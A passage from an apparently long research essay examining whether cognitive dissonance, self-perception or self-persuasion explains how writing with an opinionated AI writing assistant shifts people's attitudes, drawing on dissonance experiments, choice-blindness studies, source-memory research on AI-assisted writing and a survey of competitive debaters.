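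Writers also have easier ways to relieve their discomfort than changing their minds. Participants in the 1959 experiment could not take back the lie they had told the woman, but someone who feels uneasy about a sentence in an unfinished post can delete it. Once they have posted it, they can tell themselves that the assistant wrote it. Earlier dissonance research found that people sometimes deny responsibility or decide that the matter is unimportant instead of changing their attitude. Both responses must be tempting for a person writing to a stranger on an imitation website.

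The interviews are consistent with this, since the annoyance Bhat and colleagues' participants described seldom came from having said something they rejected. Interviews could miss mild or unconscious discomfort. Still, the students in the replication readily reported on a questionnaire that they felt conflicted, and researchers could easily ask people a similar question straight after they write with an AI assistant.

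If dissonance were the main cause of the shift, attitudes in the AI experiments should change most among people who disagree with the assistant but accept its text anyway, and hardly at all among those who accept none of its text and write what they think. Dolan writes that attitudes did shift among people who accepted nothing, which, if true, doesn't fit the second prediction.

The warnings in the second 2026 experiment also test the theory. In its stricter versions, a warning before writing should increase dissonance, because the writer can foresee being led astray and accepts the text anyway. An explanation afterwards should reduce dissonance by letting the writer blame the assistant's bias. Neither made a noticeable difference. The experiment could have missed small effects in opposite directions, but its results don't support the theory.

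### Comparing the two effects

Arguing for higher fees and writing with a slanted assistant had similar effects on attitudes. The essay shifted attitudes by 0.26 standard deviations compared with a neutral essay. The assistants in the 2023 experiment shifted them by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, and the one in the first 2026 experiment by at least about 0.25.

The raw shifts are also similar in points, but they were measured on scales of different lengths. The essay moved students 0.46 points on a nine-point scale, about 6% of the scale's range. The 2026 assistant moved people almost half a point on a five-point scale, about 12% of the range. The standardised effects are closer together because most students opposed higher fees and gave similar answers, and a given shift produces a larger d when answers vary less.

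The students also started out nearly unanimous about a policy that would cost them money, whereas the 2023 experiment used a topic on which few people have firm views. The neutral group in the replication wrote about other policies, so the 0.26 includes any effect of spending five minutes thinking about fees. The AI experiments made a stricter comparison, because their control groups wrote about the same topic as everyone else.

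Even so, the effect sizes allow a rough check on how much dissonance could explain. Suppose that writers who accept text from an assistant that truly contradicts their views shift by 0.26 standard deviations, as the students did, and that nobody else shifts at all. An average shift of 0.2 would then require about three quarters of writers to accept such text (0.2 / 0.26 = 0.77). If only one in five did, each of them would have to shift by one standard deviation, almost four times as much as the students.

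Neither seems likely, since about a quarter of the 2023 participants accepted no suggestions, and those who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer than those who agreed. People with weaker attitudes may be easier to move, which would lower the share required, but weaker attitudes should also produce less dissonance. The theory can therefore explain at most a small part of the average shift, though it might explain why a few individuals changed a lot.

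Dissonance theory fits better when someone uses an assistant to argue a case that they did not choose. A press officer might ask a chatbot to defend a decision they privately oppose, edit the draft and publish it under their own name. The text obviously contradicts their belief, and they can't delete it once it is out. Older versions of the theory would have predicted little change in belief, because the press officer was only following orders. In the replication, students who were told to write changed their attitudes as much as those who had agreed to, so being required to make the case may protect a writer's beliefs less than psychologists once thought.

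## Inferring one's view from one's own text

Writers who accept an AI assistant's suggestion because nothing in it seems wrong have little to feel uncomfortable about, so dissonance theory does not easily explain a change in their attitudes. Self-perception theory can explain the change without any discomfort, because it only requires that writers infer their attitudes from what they wrote.

### Bem's theory and his simulations

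The social psychologist Daryl Bem proposed self-perception theory in 1965 and set it out more fully in 1967 and 1972. EBSCO's *Self-perception theory (SPT)* describes two postulates. The first is that people learn about their own attitudes and emotions partly by inferring them from their behaviour and its circumstances. The second is that when the inner cues to an attitude are weak or ambiguous, a person is in much the same position as an outside observer, who has only the behaviour and circumstances to go on.

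Someone who is asked whether they like jazz may have no ready answer, but remember that they have put it on most evenings this month and say yes. This inference is weaker when an outside cause explains the behaviour. If their flatmate chose the music, they can learn very little about their own taste from those evenings.

Bem used this idea to reinterpret the dollar experiment, in which students paid $1 to call a dull task enjoyable later rated it higher than students paid $20. In his 1967 paper, he described a participant to people who had not taken part and asked them to estimate how much the participant had enjoyed the task. They thought the man paid $1 had enjoyed it more than the man paid $20. These observers had told no lie, so they had nothing to feel uncomfortable about, yet their estimates showed the same pattern that Festinger and Carlsmith had attributed to discomfort. Presumably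 they reasoned that $20 would make most people lie, whereas someone who praised the task for $1 might have meant it. Bem suggested that the original participants had reasoned about themselves in the same way.

The simulations show only that such reasoning could have produced the result. If a friend skips lunch, I can guess correctly that they are hungry, but they don't work it out that way. The participants had also spent an hour with the spools and pegs, so they should have had a fairly clear sense of how dull the task was, while Bem's observers had to guess.

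In a later experiment, each observer watched a real participant do the dull task and then lie about it. *Attitude change and attitude attribution* reports that the observers' estimates followed the participants' own ratings very closely. But the observers attributed the least enjoyment to people who had freely chosen to lie. By Bem's reasoning, they should have attributed the most to these people, because no order explained the lie.

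Wegner and Finstuen (1977) argue that the results of these simulations depend on what observers focus on. Observers who focus on the person explain the behaviour by that person's own motivation, and their answers resemble those of participants thinking about themselves. Observers who focus on the situation look for outside reasons. If the same is true of people who write with AI, a writer absorbed in their post may take it as a sign of their views, while one who pays attention to the assistant may attribute the same sentences to the software.

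### Acceptable and unacceptable positions

Psychologists spent several years running experiments meant to decide between self-perception theory and dissonance theory. Critics objected that the experiments could not do this, because each theory could explain most of the results that supposedly favoured the other.

Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977), in *Dissonance and self-perception*, proposed that dissonance theory and self-perception theory were each right about different cases. They distinguished between a person's latitude of acceptance, all the positions on an issue that the person finds acceptable, and their latitude of rejection, the positions they find unacceptable. Endorsing an unacceptable position produces dissonance, while endorsing an acceptable one does not but may still affect what the person infers about their own attitude.

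For example, nine statements about social media might run from 1 ("it does nothing but harm") to 9 ("it does nothing but good"). A person who would choose 6 might also find 4, 5 and 7 acceptable and reject the rest. If this person writes a post that amounts to a 2, they should feel uncomfortable. If the post amounts to a 4, they should feel fine, but when someone asks their opinion afterwards, they may think of the post and answer 5 instead of 6.

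To test the proposal, Fazio and colleagues gave some participants an outside stimulus that they could blame for any tension they felt. If discomfort drives attitude change, people who think the discomfort comes from something else have no reason to change their minds. If people only infer their attitudes from their behaviour, having something to blame should make no difference. Among participants given the stimulus, those who had committed themselves to an acceptable position changed their attitudes compared with a low-choice group, but those who had committed themselves to a position they rejected did not.

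Ronis and Greenwald questioned this division in 1979. Fazio and colleagues answered in *On the relationship of data to theory* (1979) that the division could explain both their own data and the earlier literature, while neither theory could do so alone. Festinger's original version of dissonance theory does leave some room for doubt, because his fraction has no cut-off at the edge of what a person finds acceptable. Somebody who would choose 6 but argues for 4 should therefore feel at least a little dissonance. However, this doesn't easily explain why these participants changed their attitudes even when they could blame any tension on something else.

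A more serious problem today is that both halves of the 1977 result depend on comparing people who had more choice with people who had less, and Vaidis and colleagues found no effect of choice in 39 laboratories. This is a problem for Bem's theory as well as Festinger's. An order to write an essay is an outside cause, much like a $20 payment, so students who had to write should have inferred less about their attitudes from their essays than students who agreed to.

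A supporter of self-perception theory could reasonably reply that the theory applies mainly to people who don't already know what they think, whereas those students did, since they almost unanimously opposed higher fees. A fairer test would use essays for positions that students found acceptable. Vaidis and colleagues left out a group arguing for its own view because doing so can strengthen that view, as self-perception theory predicts.

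### Where accepted suggestions fall

Most suggestions that writers accept probably fall within their latitude of acceptance, since writers mainly keep sentences they agree with. The whole post may still fall outside it, because a writer whose attitude is at 6 can agree with five criticisms that together express an attitude of 3. But writers can see the post growing and can add a sentence defending what it criticises, so posts far outside their latitude of acceptance should be fairly rare.

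The theory also requires that people have only weak inner cues about what they believe, which is more likely on some topics than others. Many participants in the 2023 experiment may never have asked themselves whether social media is good for society overall, so a post they wrote five minutes earlier would be useful evidence of their own view. More people already know their position on topics such as the death penalty, so self-perception should produce smaller shifts there. Comparing people with strong and weak prior views in the second 2026 experiment could show whether it does.

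Writers who ask themselves whether they agree with a suggestion must have some inner cue to their view on that point, so accepting the sentence tells them nothing new about it. But their overall verdict on the topic remains open. Someone can be sure that social media spreads false stories and that it keeps families in touch, without ever having weighed one against the other. If the assistant has filled the post with points about false stories and bullying, the writer may look back over it and conclude that they must be rather critical of social media. This would explain how people can agree with everything they accept and still end up with a different opinion.

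Self-perception could also affect people who accepted none of the assistant's words, as long as its suggestions influenced what they typed. They typed every word themselves, so they should see the text as especially good evidence of what they think. But if their essays were no more one-sided than those of people without an assistant, they would have no new evidence from which to infer their views, and self-perception could not explain a shift in their attitudes.

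### Evidence that discomfort matters

If self-perception were the whole explanation for why advocacy changes attitudes, then discomfort should be irrelevant. Several experiments from the 1970s onwards suggest otherwise.

In *Dissonance and the pill*, Zanna and Cooper (1974) had 77 male first-year students write essays against their own views, with either high or low choice about doing so. The students had just taken a pill, supposedly for a separate study. The researchers told one group that the pill would make them tense, another that it would relax them, and a third that it would do neither. In the third group, students with high choice changed their attitudes more than those with low choice. This difference almost vanished among students who could blame their tension on the pill, and it grew among those who thought the pill should have relaxed them. This result is hard to explain with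 Bem's theory, because an outside observer reading the essays would have no reason to care what pill the writer had taken.

In 1978, Cooper, Zanna and Taves gave participants real drugs and found that a mild sedative reduced the attitude change after writing an essay against one's own view, while a mild stimulant increased it. Croyle and Cooper found in 1983 that writing such essays also raised skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with stress. They measured skin conductance and attitude change in separate sessions, so they could not show that the people who sweated more were the ones who changed their minds. Losch and Cacioppo (1990), in *Cognitive dissonance may enhance sympathetic tonus*, measured both together and concluded that people change their attitudes to reduce the unpleasant feeling rather than the bodily arousal.

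These experiments share the weaknesses of the wider dissonance literature. Zanna and Cooper divided 77 students among six conditions, about 13 in each, and their main result again depends on the choice effect. The multilab replication found that students felt more conflicted after arguing for higher fees, but not that this feeling changed their attitudes. Arguing against one's own view is probably unpleasant, but it is less certain that the unpleasantness is what changes people's minds.

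The arousal studies have limited relevance to people writing with an assistant, because all of them used essays that contradicted the writer's view, and few accepted suggestions do that. They are evidence against self-perception as a full explanation of advocacy's effects, but they don't rule it out as an explanation when a writer drifts from one acceptable position to another.

### Answers that people never gave

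A better way to isolate self-perception is to change only what people believe they have done. Researchers do this with a method called choice blindness. In the original 2005 version, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters then sometimes handed them the other photograph. Many participants didn't notice and readily explained why they preferred a face they had turned down.

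Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) applied the method to political opinions in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. Swedish students used a tablet to rate their agreement, from 0 to 100, with 12 proposals about health care, schools and the environment, such as returning control of schools from local councils to the state. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with them. The software had secretly moved two of these, chosen at random, to the opposite side of the scale, so a student who had marked 80 might now see 25.

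All the students read each proposal aloud and said whether, according to the rating on the screen, they agreed with it. Half also had to explain why they held that view. Anyone who thought a rating was wrong could press a button to change it. The students rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later and once more about a week later. The first experiment had 140 participants, and the second, which repeated the procedure, had 232.

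Participants accepted about half of the altered answers as their own (51.6% in the first experiment and 49.6% in the second). They were more likely to correct an answer if they had originally been confident about it. People who did better on a short test of analytical thinking also corrected more answers, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

Their later ratings moved towards the answers they had never given. Combining both experiments, Strandberg and colleagues' estimates imply the following average shifts from the original answer, in points on the 100-point scale:

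| | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the altered answer and explained it | 30.3 | 20.2 |
| Accepted the altered answer without explaining it | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Corrected the altered answer after explaining or starting to | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Corrected the altered answer, no explanation requested | 3.0 | 1.5 |

In the first experiment, 41% of the ratings for altered answers that participants had accepted were still on the opposite side of the scale from the original a week later, compared with 12% for unaltered answers. In the second, the figures were 47% and 17%.

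Participants chose which altered answers to accept, so the large shifts in the first two rows don't come from a randomized comparison. People with weaker opinions accepted more and may also be easier to move. It is safer to compare all the altered answers, corrected or not, with the unaltered ones. By that measure, ratings had moved by 12.8 points after a few minutes and about 4.6 after a week in the first experiment, and by 12.1 and about 7.3 in the second. These effects are much smaller, but a false record of a person's own answer was enough to produce them.

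This is quite strong evidence for self-perception, especially in the participants who only confirmed their answers. Nobody showed them any new arguments, so exposure can't explain their shift. Nobody asked them to produce any either, although some may have silently thought of a few. They also believed the rating was theirs, so they had no reason to think the researchers wanted them to change it. Strandberg and colleagues argue that people infer their attitudes from what they believe they said before, and that this is a sensible use of the evidence rather than a sign of irrationality.

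Two other explanations are possible. Participants might have remembered the altered mark and repeated it to be consistent, although this seems less likely after a week, when the proposals were mixed in with new ones. They may also have felt committed to the position because they had stated it aloud to another person. Strandberg and colleagues mention this possibility and suggest varying how committed people feel.

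### The role of giving reasons

People who accepted an altered answer and explained it shifted about 50% more than people who only confirmed one, and almost twice as much a week later. Strandberg and colleagues conclude that making up reasons strengthens the change. Strandberg's doctoral thesis on choice blindness in studies held close to real elections, *The malleability of political attitudes*, also identifies this reasoning as an important part of the attitude changes.

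The comparison is less reliable than it looks, however, because being asked for reasons seems to have affected which answers people accepted. In both experiments, people asked to explain their answers corrected about ten percentage points more of the altered ones, though the difference was not statistically significant in either. The request may have prompted corrections from people who would have found the altered answer hard to defend. Those who still accepted it would then be a more easily persuaded group, and they might have shifted further even if giving reasons had no effect.

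Counting every altered answer avoids this problem, but it reduces the extra shift among people who gave reasons to about 3 points in each experiment, and neither result is statistically significant. These figures don't contradict Strandberg and colleagues' conclusion, because an effect confined to the half of the answers that people accepted would look smaller in the full set. However, their conclusion is less certain than the basic finding that a false record changes later answers.

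Explanations in the second experiment lasted between 36 and 255 seconds, and among accepted answers their length had practically no relationship to the change in attitude. Participants who spent longer on answers they eventually corrected did shift somewhat more. The researchers' informal impression was that these people often began defending the altered answer before they realised it wasn't theirs. People who write with an assistant could easily do something similar, by accepting a sentence, adding a reason for it and then deleting both.

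### Remembering who had the idea

Choice blindness depends on people mistaking the altered answer for their own. Writers using an assistant know at the time which words come from it, so their situation most resembles choice blindness if they later forget. Memory of where an idea or sentence came from is called source memory.

Psychologists think that people rarely store a clear record of where an idea came from. They infer the source from other features of the memory, such as what the page looked like or how much effort it took to think of the idea. When these features are faint, people go by how easily the idea comes to mind. In experiments without AI, participants who had alternated between solving word puzzles and copying out someone else's sentences later mixed up the two. An AI suggestion that appears in the right place, continues the writer's own sentence and is easy to edit seems likely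 to cause the same mistake.

*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) tested source memory in 184 adults in the US and UK. The participants thought of five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. They had a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. When they had the chatbot, they had to copy its text and could only delete parts of it. Otherwise, they had to type everything themselves. About a week later, they saw their sentences again, mixed with new ones, and said whether they had come up with each idea and written each sentence alone or with AI support.

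| Who supplied the idea and the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Both by the participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Idea with AI, sentence by the participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Idea by the participant, sentence with AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Both with AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When participants had taken an idea from the chatbot but written the sentence themselves, they identified the idea's source less accurately than the 50% expected from guessing, so they usually remembered the idea as their own. In this condition, they were slightly more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. Participants also overestimated their overall accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

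Zindulka and colleagues used a statistical model to separate memories from lucky guesses. When participants recognised an item, they remembered the source of the idea only 39% of the time and the source of the sentence 62% of the time. When they didn't remember the source, they guessed, attributing 57% of those ideas to themselves but 60% of those sentences to the AI. Perhaps they associated polished sentences with a chatbot but had no similar stylistic clue for ideas.

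Some of the answers counted as errors may have been correct. A participant could type an idea into the chatbot, get it back in better words and copy it. The study would count the idea as produced with AI, but the participant might fairly remember it as their own. The chatbot sat in a panel beside the text, and Zindulka and colleagues point out that inline suggestions could give different results. I expect people would be worse at remembering which text came from inline suggestions, because there is no separate panel to remember and no copying to do, but the study can't confirm this.

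The mixed conditions are the most relevant to writing with an assistant, because writers sometimes take an idea from a suggestion and put it in their own words. Those are probably the ideas they are most likely to claim as their own a week later. An idea is also more likely than its wording to affect what they believe.

### Claiming a text without feeling that it is one's own

People can correctly remember that someone else wrote a text and still feel that it is theirs. This feeling is called psychological ownership, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. A politician, for example, can feel that a speech is theirs while knowing that somebody else wrote it, or can read it out under their own name without feeling any connection to it.

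Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025), in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, interviewed 18 creative writers who had tried an AI co-writing system. They found three kinds of ownership, based on the text's style, its ideas and the effort the writer had put in. They also report, from earlier research, that people feel less ownership when they write less of the text themselves. Someone who accepts most of a post from an assistant should therefore feel that little of it is theirs.

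Yet people often claim authorship of such texts. Carrera and colleagues and Zindulka and colleagues both describe work by Draxler and colleagues, who call this the AI ghostwriter effect. Draxler's participants felt little ownership of AI-generated text but did not publicly name the AI as its author. They were also more willing to claim texts written with an AI's help than texts written with another person's. Participants felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text, but feeling ownership and claiming authorship did not always go together.

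If self-perception depends on a feeling of ownership, it should have less effect on people who put their name on a post without feeling that it is theirs. They would have little reason to infer their opinions from it. In Abdulhai and colleagues' study, heavy users of a chatbot rated their essays as less in their own voice.

But the theory may not need ownership in that sense. A person who signs a petition didn't write it and may dislike its style, but they can still infer from having signed it that they support the cause. Accepting a suggestion is similar, because the writer chose not to reject it and then posted the result under their own name. Ownership of the ideas is probably the kind that matters here, out of the three that Carrera and colleagues describe. A writer who thinks "I wouldn't have put it like that, but it's what I believe" disowns the wording but still owns the ideas.

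### What the theory predicts about AI authorship

If writers infer their attitudes from their posts, the inference should be weaker when an assistant is plainly responsible for the text, just as a $20 payment weakens it. The inference should be stronger if writers forget what the assistant contributed.

Suppose a writer thinks they are equally likely to be critical or favourable towards social media on balance. When writing alone, they would produce a mostly critical post 80% of the time if they were critical and 20% of the time if they were favourable. If they produce a critical post, they can therefore be 80% sure that they are critical, because 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. With a critical assistant, these chances might rise to 90% and 60%, since the assistant makes critical posts more likely whatever the writer's view. The same post then justifies only 60% confidence, because 0.9 / (0.9 +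 0.6) = 0.6. A writer who ignores or forgets the assistant's influence will still be 80% sure, which is too confident in an opinion that came partly from the software.

Writers forgetting that they used an assistant can't explain the shifts researchers have measured so far, because participants answered the survey shortly after writing, when most of them surely remembered. But forgetting later could make a shift last longer, or even grow. Persuasion researchers call a similar pattern the sleeper effect, in which a message from a distrusted source gains influence as people forget where it came from.

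Writers may also remember the assistant but not count it as an outside cause. The many participants who denied that it had influenced them know that it typed the sentence, but believe that they used their own judgement to decide whether to keep it.

Warning participants that the assistant was biased did little to reduce the shift in their views in the second 2026 experiment. If people infer their views from what they write (self-perception), the warnings should have reduced the shift by giving them an outside explanation for their essays. Either self-perception contributes little, or participants thought the warnings applied to the assistant's suggestions in general and not to the ones they had approved. The warnings are only an indirect test of self-perception because they concerned bias, not authorship.

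A direct test would measure both writers' attitudes and their memory of which ideas were their own, but the main studies each measured only one. Zindulka and colleagues tested memory and deliberately avoided problems that seemed opinionated. Jakesch and colleagues measured attitudes but didn't test whom writers later credited with the ideas. Researchers could combine the two by showing a random half of the writers which ideas in their post came from the assistant, just before asking for their opinion. If self-perception contributes to the shift in opinion, this reminder should reduce the shift. The reduction should be larger if writers are reminded and asked a week later, when those without the reminder have begun to mistake the assistant's ideas for their own.

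## Persuasion by one's own arguments

Neither dissonance nor self-perception depends much on the quality of the writer's arguments. A student who gave weak reasons for higher tuition fees contradicted their own view as plainly as one who gave good reasons, and could infer just as much about what they believed from having written the essay. According to the self-persuasion account, by contrast, the reasons themselves change the writer's mind, and they do so more effectively if the writer thought of them. If so, it matters whether the writer or the AI assistant supplied the reasons.

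### Why one's own arguments might convince more

*The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player* (Greenwald, 1969) lists five explanations for why people who argue for a position often come to accept it. One is cognitive dissonance. The others are that people pay more attention to arguments for the side they have to defend, search for such arguments (biased scanning), trust an argument more because it is their own, and can tailor it to what they already believe.

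As an example of tailoring, a nurse who has to argue that social media is good for society might think of the online group where colleagues swap night shifts. A leaflet could make an equally sound point about small businesses finding customers, but the nurse may have no experience that supports it.

*Examining Causal Components and a Mediating Process Underlying Self-Generated Health Arguments* (2013) tried to separate the effect of writing an argument from the effect of its matching the person's concerns. People either wrote or read arguments, for regular exercise in the first experiment and for giving up smoking in the second. The second experiment suggested that people favoured their own arguments because the content matched their health concerns, and that having written them made no difference. If so, an assistant that guessed a writer's concerns correctly could be just as convincing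 as the writer. The first experiment had only 76 participants, so the evidence is fairly weak.

People can also come up with arguments that don't fit their own values. According to a summary by the IPR Behavioral Insights Research Center, people who imagined being an opponent before arguing against their own view changed their attitudes less than people who simply argued against it. Attitudes changed more when people imagined someone who shared their values but disagreed on the policy.

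People also remember their own arguments better than arguments they read. Psychologists have found this advantage for many kinds of material that people produce themselves, and *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint* (McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2020) analysed 310 experiments on it. People can remember an argument without believing it, but a reason that still comes to mind a month later can influence a survey answer then, so self-persuasion should last longer than persuasion by reading. Greenwald cites two studies from the 1960s in which it did.

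The remaining idea, which King and Janis suggested in 1956, is that improvising a speech might weaken the speaker's silent objections to its argument. People often object this way when they read a stranger's argument, but find it hard to do while building the same case themselves.

### Speaking, listening and reading aloud

In 1954, Janis and King had students give short talks from prepared outlines while other students listened. Each student spoke on one topic and listened to talks on two others. The topics were predictions, such as how many cinemas would survive the spread of television, and each outline gave arguments for a particular answer. On two of the three topics, speakers moved further towards that answer than listeners did.

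On the third topic, speakers and listeners changed about equally. The researchers noticed that speakers on this topic had kept closer to the outline, while speakers on the other two had added more of their own points. Improvising might therefore explain why speakers changed more than listeners on those two topics, but speakers may also have felt more satisfied with their talks on them.

King and Janis tested both ideas two years later. All their participants first silently read a script about how many college students would have to serve in the armed forces, and for how long. One group then improvised the talk without the script, another read the script aloud, and a third did neither. The improvisers changed their opinions most, and reading aloud was no more effective than reading silently. Those who read aloud were more pleased with their performance than the improvisers were, so satisfaction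 does not explain the result.

Festinger and Carlsmith describe the people who read aloud as concentrating on their delivery, so they may have taken in less of the argument. That could explain why they changed their views less than the improvisers did, but the silent readers also changed less, and they had no such distraction.

Greenwald and Albert (1968) compared improvised and received arguments more directly. They assigned students to write arguments for either a general or a specialised college education. Each student then studied another participant's arguments for the opposite side. Afterwards, students leaned towards the side they had argued for, remembered their own arguments better and considered them more original. Differences in quality can't easily explain these results, because the arguments some students wrote were the same ones others read.

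### What happens before anyone writes

Greenwald's 1969 experiments raise a difficulty for all of these results. Students said whether they preferred a general or a specialised education and learned which side they would have to defend in an essay. They then judged statements about the issue and gave their opinion, but never wrote the essay. In the main experiment, which had 50 students, opinions still differed by assigned side. On a 0 to 20 scale, where higher scores favoured specialised education, students assigned to defend it averaged 12.0 and the others 9.4, a difference of about d = 0.6 after adjusting for initial preferences.

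An effect of this size before anyone had written anything suggests that part of the effect earlier researchers attributed to improvising came from having a side to defend. As Greenwald acknowledges, the students could have been composing arguments in their heads, so the result doesn't rule out self-persuasion, but it does show that self-persuasion doesn't require writing.

The students' judgements of the statements suggest how this happened. Greenwald scored them from −10 (accepting everything for general education and rejecting everything against it) to +10 (the reverse). Students on opposite sides of the issue were 8.0 points apart when they expected to defend their own view, 5.4 apart in a separate group who expected no essay, and 1.7 apart when they expected to argue against their own view. The last gap was small because those students accepted about as many statements on one side as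 on the other.

Greenwald therefore thinks "biased scanning" is a poor name. People are biased when they defend their own view, and having to argue against it may lead them to judge the evidence more fairly than usual. This makes a shift in attitude harder to condemn, since it could come from considering the other side fairly. But people using a slanted AI assistant hear mainly one side, and if they already favour that side, writing with the assistant could make them less fair-minded.

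### When improvising did not help

*Counterargumentation Inhibition as a Mediator of the Role-Playing--Attitude-Change Relationship* (Little, 1972) tested the idea that improvising an argument persuades people by weakening their silent objections. In the first of two experiments, students either improvised a speech against their own view or read one. In the second, they improvised or read a letter. If the idea were right, improvisers would have thought of fewer objections than readers and changed their attitudes more. Instead, they tended to think of more objections, and overall their attitudes changed no more than the readers' did.

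The one exception was among students in the second experiment who were told to argue back. In that group, improvisers changed their views more than readers, although both raised similar numbers of objections. Little suggests that improvising may help only when the person behind the request seems to have good intentions. This explanation came after the fact, for a result nobody had predicted, so it deserves little weight.

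The advantage of arguing over passive exposure may also depend on how important the issue is. Sarup (1981), in *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change*, notes that dissonance theory and two of its rivals make competing predictions about this. If arguing had an advantage only on important issues, self-persuasion would explain less of the shift in writers' views on topics they care little about.

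A 1970 experiment by Linder and Worchel was more favourable to the account. They gave participants some of the steps in a seven-step argument that smoking causes cancer and asked them to work out the rest. Participants who had to supply more of the steps agreed more with the conclusion. The researchers corrected any wrong steps, so everyone ended up with much the same argument, and its content can't easily explain the difference in agreement. But as Linder and Worchel pointed out, people who were working out more steps may have had less opportunity to think of objections.

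The evidence from this period is therefore mixed, and it has the same weaknesses as the dissonance research of the time, including small samples and no preregistration. The essay effect that Vaidis and colleagues found doesn't show whether writing arguments persuades people more than reading them does, because the study had no group that only read the arguments.

### How easily the reasons come

Researchers have more recently studied when self-made arguments have an advantage. Xu and Wegener (2023) point to how easy the arguments are to generate. People who quickly think of three reasons for a policy may conclude that there is a lot to be said for it. If they struggle to find a seventh, they may conclude the opposite, even though they now have more reasons.

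Wänke, Bless and Biller found in 1996 that people who had to come up with a few arguments for a position favoured it more than people who had to come up with many. People who only read the same arguments did not show this pattern, presumably because they had not experienced the difficulty of coming up with them. This is one of the few results in which producing and reading the same arguments have clearly different effects.

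A slanted assistant could be more persuasive because it makes arguments for one side easier to think of. An assistant critical of social media suggests reasons to dislike it every few seconds, while the writer has to search for reasons to like it. A writer who doesn't realize that the assistant caused this difference in effort may take it as a sign that the critical case is stronger. Nobody appears to have tested this. Researchers could simply ask people after they write how hard it was to think of points for each side, and compare the answers between assistants.

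### Writing for a reader

People also persuade themselves when they adjust a message to please its reader. *The Audience-Tuning Effect of Negative Stereotypes in Communication* describes the usual experiment. Participants read about someone whose behaviour could seem, for example, either confident or conceited. They then describe this person to a reader who supposedly likes or dislikes the person and must guess who it is. Participants give a kinder description to a reader who likes the person, and their own memory of the person later shifts in the same direction. Higgins and Rholes reported this effect in 1978 and called it "saying is believing".

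The effect has appeared in many later experiments, but only under certain conditions. Pinelli and colleagues (2022) had participants write about a person to more than one audience. Their memory of the person shifted only towards the view of the audience that had supposedly identified the person from the message. Liang, Lin and Souma (2021), in *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel*, found that people adjusted their message to a large audience when they saw the audience as a unified group and trusted its judgement. This adjustment then shifted their own impressions.

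These conditions make it uncertain how far the effect applies to AI-assisted writing. Participants in the writing experiments addressed strangers whose views they did not know, so they could not tailor their writing to those views. The assistant changed what they said, but it wasn't the reader. Some writers might treat its suggestions as a clue to what people generally think, or treat the assistant itself as a knowledgeable partner. Either could create the sense of a shared view that the effect seems to require. Using an assistant to write to a manager whose opinions the writer knows well would match the original experiments better.

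### Debaters who had to take a side

Self-persuasion is hard to study outside the laboratory because people normally argue for what they already believe. Competitive debating avoids this problem because organisers assign the sides at random. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, two in person and two online.

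The debaters learned the motion and their side, then had 15 minutes to prepare without research. They answered one survey just before the hour-long debate and another just after. One motion was that the introduction of free movement in the European Union was regrettable. One survey question was how likely it was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages for the UK in the passport-free Schengen area. If true, this would help the side proposing the motion.

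The researchers measured debaters' belief in such facts, their confidence that teams on their side would win the parallel debates, and how they divided a donation between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. The table shows how much more the proposing side favoured the motion than the opposing side did.

| | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in helpful facts (0–100) | 7.2 | 5.1 |
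| Confidence in the case (0–100), online tournaments only | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| Donation (nine steps) | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Across all four tournaments, the two sides' confidence differed by 5.9 points before the debate. They had given almost identical answers on factual questions before the tournament began, so 15 minutes of preparation was enough to separate them. Their donations differed only slightly at first, and the gap became statistically significant only after the debate.

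The differences remained after debaters had spent an hour hearing both sides. The gap in factual beliefs narrowed somewhat and the gap in confidence widened, but neither change was statistically significant. The study had a reasonable chance of detecting a halved gap but could have missed a smaller change. Debaters had evidently listened, because afterwards they could name more arguments for the other side (3.5 on average, up from 2.8). The debates did reduce the difference in factual beliefs between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters, from 4.6 points to 1.4. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that this gap shrank because debaters had to defend their assigned side but not their politics.

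In the online tournaments, about 80% of the gap in factual beliefs remained when the preliminary rounds ended on the second day, even though the debaters had argued about other motions in the meantime. None of the experiments on writing with AI followed participants for that long, but it is still far too short a period to show a lasting change.

Debaters were probably not just saying what suited them. They could win money for accurate answers, and raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. They knew their sides were assigned at random, so they had no reason to think the researchers considered their side the right one. About 19% guessed something close to the study's purpose, and excluding them did not reduce the effects. More experienced debaters' factual beliefs shifted only about half as much, but their confidence shifted just as much.

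The effects were modest, with gaps before the debate of d = 0.26 for factual beliefs and d = 0.23 for confidence. The average effect, including donations, was about a fifth of the average in seven laboratory studies of self-persuasion that the researchers reviewed. An exact replication of one of those studies found a much smaller effect than the original.

These figures also compare two groups arguing in opposite directions. If each side moved about equally, as a comparison with the judges' beliefs suggests, each moved about 0.13 from where it would otherwise have been. The effects of 0.22 and 0.19 in the 2023 writing experiment were measured against a control group that wrote without an assistant, so the two assisted groups were about 0.4 apart. The outcomes differ, and debaters are used to arguing for things they don't believe, but the comparison doesn't suggest that self-persuasion alone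 would produce a shift as large as the one with AI.

Schwardmann and colleagues also asked debaters how many arguments they had thought of for each side. On average, debaters had thought of almost one more for their own side. In a statistical analysis, this imbalance accounted for 14% of the gap in factual beliefs, 44% of the gap in confidence and 58% of the small gap in donations. These percentages are rough, because the researchers could randomly assign sides but not how many arguments debaters thought of, and a debater who is already convinced may find supporting arguments more easily. Still, they suggest that biased scanning was only part of the explanation, especially for factual beliefs. Wanting to win may have affected beliefs in other ways.

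### Finished sentences and developed ones

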